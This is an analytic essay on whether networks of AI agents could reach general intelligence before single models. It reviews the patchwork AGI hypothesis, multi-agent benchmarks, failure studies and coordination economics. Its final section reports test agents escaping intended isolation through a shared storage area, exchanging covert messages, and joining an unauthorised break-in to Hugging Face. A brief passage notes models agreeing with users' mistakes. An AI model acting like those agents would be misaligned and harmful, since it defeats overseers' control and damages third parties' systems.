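In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out their patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that a network of AI agents could reach general intelligence before any of its members did. They started from the observation that models' abilities are uneven, so a model that reasons at PhD level about one hard problem can make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Agents that are weak in different areas might compensate for one another's weaknesses.

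An agent in such a network would pass each task to whichever agent had the best skills or tools for it. If no agent was good enough, the agents would divide the task, restate it or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
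3. Agent D can run code, so it analyses the trends in those figures.
4. Agent A turns the results into a summary.

None of the four can produce the report alone, so this is the composition claim with agents in place of expert systems. The agents differ partly in their tools and partly in their scaffolding, the instructions and software that developers build around a model. Scaffolding that takes a model through an accountant's checks may make it worse at other work, so developers can create specialists without meaning to. Protocols such as MCP and Agent2Agent let agents find and use one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the skills.

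They also argue that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models' prices fell sharply, a model specialised for one job might still be cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market with countless specialised models, in which much of the progress comes from better ways of sending each task to the right one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, rather than a single machine.

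Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services as a precedent. Drexler expected people to plan the services that built other services, but Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about general intelligence that nobody plans and that people may not notice at first. It might emerge gradually as agents accumulate skills, or suddenly if someone connects a better orchestrator to existing agents and makes the whole network far more capable. Unlike Vinge's version of the emergence claim, this one specifies a mechanism. How soon it could happen would depend on how cheaply businesses can connect agents and hand work to them.

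Nobody could detect a patchwork AGI by testing one system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can do, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily, which they call "intelligence cores". These clusters seem the weakest sign, because agents can exchange many messages without accomplishing much. A network that included people would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and gave people only narrow jobs.

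A network can meet their main criterion, routinely solving tasks no member can solve alone, just because its members have different tools. Agent D can't search for filings because nobody gave it a search tool. With one, it might write the whole report. A fair test would have to compare the team with its best member after giving that member all the team's tools and as much computing as the team used.

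### General models in place of narrow ones

Agents A, B, C and D could all be copies of one language model, which removes much of what made the expert systems fail. Stefik had warned that pieces of knowledge add up only when something intelligent enough integrates them, and every agent in the network can now do some of the integrating. If Agent C finds a 3 in a column headed "revenue", it can check the rest of the page to see whether this means millions or billions.

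It also changes what a successful team would prove. If all n members are copies of one model with the same tools, then

S₁ = S₂ = … = Sₙ

and combining them adds nothing to coverage. The team can still do better than one copy by working on several things at once, by giving each copy less to keep track of, by having copies check one another, or just by doing more computation. These are useful advantages. But they come from organising systems that were already broad, and the prediction of the 1980s was about narrow ones.

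### Anthropic's research team

Anthropic built a commercial system of this kind to answer questions that need a lot of searching, and described it in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context (the text it can take into account), which may overflow. It then creates subagents, usually three to five, which search at the same time and return their findings. The lead agent can create more subagents if the findings aren't sufficient, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end.

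On Anthropic's own test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team found the right answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

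However, the team and the single agent did not have the same token budget. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic wrote that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

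A single agent with four times the budget might have closed much of the gap, though probably not all of it, since one agent's context eventually fills up and searching in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent. But the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from cooperation.

The early versions coordinated badly. They created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with constant updates. In one case, the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, and one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers fixed much of this by instructing the lead agent how to describe a subtask and how many subagents to use. People therefore designed a good part of the coordination, as they had for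 Hearsay-II. Anthropic also warned that teams were a poor fit for most programming, because the parts of a program depend on one another too much to divide easily.

### Five ways to organise the same models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (Yubin Kim led this work; a different Kim led the study of societies of thought.) They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and prompts in each arrangement. In an independent team, the agents didn't communicate, and the system simply joined their answers together. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

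The table shows the single agents' average score and the percentage by which two kinds of team scored above or below it.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work of a junior financial analyst (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information across websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Common office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
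| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the video game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The first row is almost a direct test of the financial-report example, and it supports Tomašev and colleagues. The centralised team raised the average from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. One agent looked into news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, while the single agent had to do these things in sequence and made little progress on any of them. But the single agent had all the tools and completed about a third of the tasks, so the team was better at work that one model could already sometimes do.

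Dividing a task among agents can create unnecessary work, as it did in Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent on these tasks, and the best team scored 39 per cent lower.

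Across all the tasks and teams, the average change in performance was −0.3 per cent. Kim and colleagues concluded that teams help when the parts of a task are independent, and hurt when each step depends on the one before. They also found that adding agents tended to make things worse once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This threshold looks like a rough guide at best. Decentralised teams gained 5.6 per cent on the office tasks, although single agents were already well above the threshold, and centralised teams did badly on the command-line tasks, although single agents were well below it. The full statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in new cases, but it identified the best arrangement 87 per cent of the time.

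It's less clear whether the single agents had as much computing as the teams. Kim and colleagues gave each team and each single agent the same maximum total of reasoning rounds, so each member of a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone. They describe the total tokens as matched in one place, but elsewhere they report that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, with centralised teams using nearly four times as many. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses are more convincing than their gains. A team that does worse despite using more computing has a problem with its organisation, but some of the improvement in finance may have come from the extra tokens.

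### Errors at the hand-offs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks, using seven popular frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely analysing 150 of the records. Some failures came from the system's design, such as an unclear division of roles. Others happened between agents, when one withheld or misread information another needed. The rest were failures to check the result properly.

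The failure rates were high, reaching 86.7 per cent according to *AgenTracer* (2025), which describes a tool for finding the agent responsible for a failure. These rates alone don't show that a single agent would have done better, since the tasks may have been hard. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, are also old by the standards of late 2026. Cemri and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote that better models would be "insufficient" to prevent all the failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

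Part of the difficulty is that small errors compound. If ten agents work in sequence and each is right 95 per cent of the time, they finish only about 60 per cent of jobs correctly (0.95¹⁰). This assumes that their errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A single agent that takes ten steps has the same problem, but a team adds hand-offs, which can fail too. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes 82 per cent of ten-step jobs correctly. Dividing the steps among ten such agents creates nine hand-offs, and if one hand-off in a hundred loses something important, the team finishes only 75 per cent correctly.

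Teams can also catch errors, which is one of the best arguments for using them. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do each step and accepting the answer they agree on. The table shows how much different kinds of checking would help the ten agents that are right 95 per cent of the time.

| Arrangement | Each step correct | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 95% | 60% |
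| A checker finds and fixes half the errors | 97.5% | 78% |
| Three agents vote, and make errors independently | 99.3% | 93% |
| Three agents vote, but share four out of five errors | 96% | 66% |

The last row is the realistic concern, because three copies of one model are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way. Voting then takes three times the computation and barely helps. A checker with different information, such as the original filing or the output of a program, should be more useful than another copy of the model reading the same text.

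*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that checking each agent separately isn't enough, since agents can interact badly even when each works as its designers intended. The florist's weather program could correctly report the snow at six in the morning, and her route program could correctly plan an afternoon journey. The mistake would be using the morning's report for the afternoon's journey, and someone would find it only by checking the whole plan.

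Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. The larger figure, which other researchers have repeated, is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records. It isn't a ratio of failed tasks. Single agents failed 53 per cent of tasks on average and independent teams failed 63 per cent, about 1.2 times as many.

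### The same budget for one agent

A developer with a fixed computing budget can give all of it to one agent or divide it among several. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) centers on this choice and assumes that extra computing helps an agent less and less. For example, suppose an agent's score rises by five points each time its computing doubles. If four agents share the budget equally, each has two doublings less than a single agent with the whole budget, and so starts ten points behind it. The team is worthwhile only if working together adds more than ten points.

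Recent results mostly favour single agents over teams. Imas and colleagues cite experiments, including some by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which adding agents improved performance roughly half as much as letting one agent reason for longer. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes replacing a team with one agent that has a library of skills (written instructions it can use when needed). This agent performed about as well as the team while using far fewer tokens and less time.

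But one agent could manage only so many skills. Beyond a certain number, it began to choose the wrong ones, mainly because skills resembled one another and less because of the library's size. An agent with one skill for forecasting snowfall and another for estimating snow on the road might easily confuse them. Grouping the skills and having the agent choose a group first reduced the problem. Finding the right specialist is therefore still hard even when every specialist is a page of instructions for the same model.

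In most of these experiments, agents complete a task without further human input, whereas a customer-service agent has to keep dealing with a person. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested teams of agents in settings where the user could also act, and concluded that "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design".

A team's size also affects its cost. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in a system for building applications, tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, though total tokens kept rising as the team grew. (The title refers to a 1975 book arguing that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.) The result is useful for estimating costs, but it is little evidence of whether a team of eight produced better applications, because each agent may simply have done less.

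Teams can still be useful. A company may be willing to pay four times as much to get an answer in ten minutes instead of an hour, and some jobs contain more material than one agent can keep in its context. But these advantages give only limited support to the idea that general intelligence will first appear in a team.

### The average trap

The experiments tested the teams that developers have built so far. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, argue from theory that systems of agents are a better path to AGI than making one model bigger. Their first argument is that a model trained on everything has to compromise. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, and the best value is 0 for one task and 2 for another. The loss on each task is the square of the number's distance from that task's best value. A model trained equally on both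 tasks settles on 1 and has a loss of 1 on each, while two specialists would have no loss. Liao and colleagues call this the "average trap" and prove that some penalty remains whenever the tasks have different best settings.

Their second argument is about how much data a system needs. Let N be the number of training examples, K the number of kinds of task, D the number of features needed to describe all the tasks together, and d the largest number that any one kind of task depends on. They estimate the error of a team of specialists, divided by the error of one general model, as

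K × N^(1/D − 1/d)

With ten kinds of task, D = 12 and d = 3, the team has nearly twice the general model's error when there are a thousand examples, because the ten specialists' errors add up. With a million examples, it has about a third of the general model's error, and its advantage grows with more data.

The mathematics is reasonable, but the assumptions favour the team. The formula assumes that the right specialist is chosen every time, or nearly so, which has been among the hardest problems for every network of programs since the 1980s. It also lets the team benefit from the fact that each task depends on only a few features, while assuming that the general model doesn't discover this. But a large network can learn which features matter to a task, for example that the price of a toll doesn't depend on the depth of the snow.

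The average trap has a similar weakness. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and its input specifies the task, so it can handle a translation differently from a sum. Many different settings of such a model may do almost equally well on one task, and one of them may also be close to the best for other tasks. How much a general model has to compromise is therefore an empirical question. In the mathematics and programming contests, the strongest general models did at least as well as weaker ones with specialised training. Developers can also put specialists inside one model, as in a mixture of experts, a connection that Liao and colleagues themselves discuss.

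### A missing layer of control

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, thinks language models already contain most of what general intelligence needs, but lack a way to control it. He agrees with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that today's AI systems all work like the fast, automatic part of human thinking. LeCun concludes that researchers need a different kind of system, which learns a model of how the world behaves. Chang would instead add a layer that picks out the relevant knowledge, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, remembers earlier commitments and decides when several agents have discussed something enough.

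Chang demonstrates how much control matters with a subtraction problem. After seeing two examples in which the minus sign means addition, such as "7 − 4 = 11", every leading model he tested answered that 8 − 3 is 11. The models could still subtract, but a few words of context had led them to add instead. Chang's slogan is "Capability is not coordination", and he reports that some models become more inclined to agree with a user's mistake as they become more capable.

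The experiment also suggests an objection. The model changed its behaviour in response to two examples, without a separate layer, so a single model can already do some of the coordinating. Developers may be able to train it to do more, as when o3 learned to check its own programs and no longer needed the procedure people had designed for o1-ioi. Chang's layer would control models that are already broad, so even if he is right, a network of narrow systems may need more than better coordination.

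LeCun and several co-authors argue instead for specialisation. They say that people are less general than they suppose, and that AI researchers should aim for systems that learn particular skills quickly and surpass people at them, rather than systems that match everything a person can do. Specialised programs such as AlphaFold are good evidence that this can work. But a system that could quickly learn any important skill would be general by Chollet's definition, even if it used only one skill at a time. The argument is therefore a better objection to imitating people than to pursuing generality, and it does not explain where the ability to learn would come from.

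### An archipelago of experts

In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, questions whether a general intelligence needs anything to unite its skills. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their main example is the inverse square law, a single idea that applies to gravity, light and sound. In their view, a vast collection of separate calculators wouldn't be intelligent, however many problems it solved.

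Kilov thinks this standard would rule out most human thinking. Psychologists asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. Some participants had just read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version of the experiment, only 3 out of 15 of them found the answer when nobody told them the story was relevant.

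Experts can be just as limited. Radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Wally in a crowded picture. Chess masters remember positions from real games extremely well, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. Skilled bridge players had more trouble than beginners when researchers changed the rules. Kilov concludes that experts seem flexible mostly because they have seen so many cases. He argues that if we count brittle expertise as intelligence in people, we must, to be consistent, also accept an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of specialised modules with no shared principles, as a general intelligence.

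This is the best philosophical defence of the old forecast, because it denies that the missing general core was ever necessary. It also fits the evidence about how narrow expertise can be. But the tumour experiment can support the other side. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one version and about three-quarters got at least part of the way in another. The participants could apply an idea from warfare to medicine once they were given a hint. An archipelago would still need something to give that hint, and a military history module that can't interpret a medical question couldn't use it.

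Kilov's evidence also concerns experts who have finished learning. A radiologist may be bad at bridge, but she could learn it within a month without anyone building her a bridge module. Kilov accepts that people sometimes transfer ideas between fields, although he thinks they usually do so by adding more specialised knowledge. The archipelago of narrow systems could meet a definition of AGI that counts useful tasks, but to meet one that requires learning new tasks, it would have to build new specialised systems itself.

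### Coordination as a scarce skill

The economic model of Imas and colleagues explains why good specialists can form a bad team. If c is the average coordination score of a firm's members, the most productive number of workers in their example is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

A score of 0.75 gives the firm of six in the earlier example, 0.9 gives about 16, and 0.99 gives 174. The best size grows without limit as the score approaches 1, the threshold in their model. Making the workers better at their jobs raises output but doesn't change the best size.

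Coordination can therefore be more valuable than it looks. Imas and colleagues add two coordinators who are bad at both coding and writing and would earn 0.70 each working alone. In a firm with coders and writers, they earn 2.41. A test that measures each worker separately would rank them last. Tests could likewise undervalue AI agents that coordinate well, since nearly all of them measure one model at a time.

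Copies of an AI model can pass on everything they have worked out without summarising it, and they don't compete for promotion. These advantages over people might eventually take copies past the threshold, but Imas and colleagues describe today's models as fairly poor at coordinating. They cite a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and gave most of the credit to single agents that can work for a long time. Other work at OpenAI suggests one reason for the difficulty. Agents trained as a team readily settle into working separately and don't learn to divide up the job.

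The threshold depends on the formula, which Imas and colleagues admit is somewhat ad hoc. Passing on everything also adds work, because the next copy has to process it all. If an agent hands over 100,000 tokens of work to nine others, the team processes 900,000 tokens before any of them does anything new. A very large team might not be worthwhile even with perfect communication.

Patchwork AGI faces a more serious problem in the same model. The coders and writers nearly tripled their competence by combining because they were good at different things, but combining two copies of one AI model leaves their average skills unchanged. Tomašev and colleagues list shared base models among the advantages of AI teams, since copies should have fewer misunderstandings. But the more alike the members are, the fewer gaps they can fill for one another. The members of a patchwork have to be varied enough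 to cover many fields and similar enough to work together. Lenat and Feigenbaum faced much the same problem when they looked for common ground between expert systems.

General models reduce this problem because they share a broad base and can still have different tools, instructions and training. *From AGI to ASI* places collectives after AGI, as one of four ways AI might advance further. The others are making AGI systems bigger, finding a new approach to AI, and having AI improve itself.

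### An unplanned network

Imas and colleagues also mention an incident from July 2026 that comes closer to spontaneous cooperation than any of the planned experiments. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents found a storage area they could all reach and used it as a message board, exchanging about 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents then took part in an unauthorised break-in to Hugging Face's systems.

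Nobody had given these agents a directory, an orchestrator or a protocol for working together, but they found a channel, understood one another's messages and joined in a common effort. The expert systems of the 1980s could not have done this. Their cooperation is good evidence that a network of capable agents can organise itself without a plan, and it makes the concern about unnoticed networks more credible.

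It is weaker evidence that the network was more intelligent than its members. The agents had organised themselves around false beliefs about how the test would score them, and they didn't correct those beliefs by sharing them with hundreds of others. The number of agents involved also doesn't show that the break-in needed so many. To find out, someone would have to give one agent the same tools and total computing power and see how far it got.
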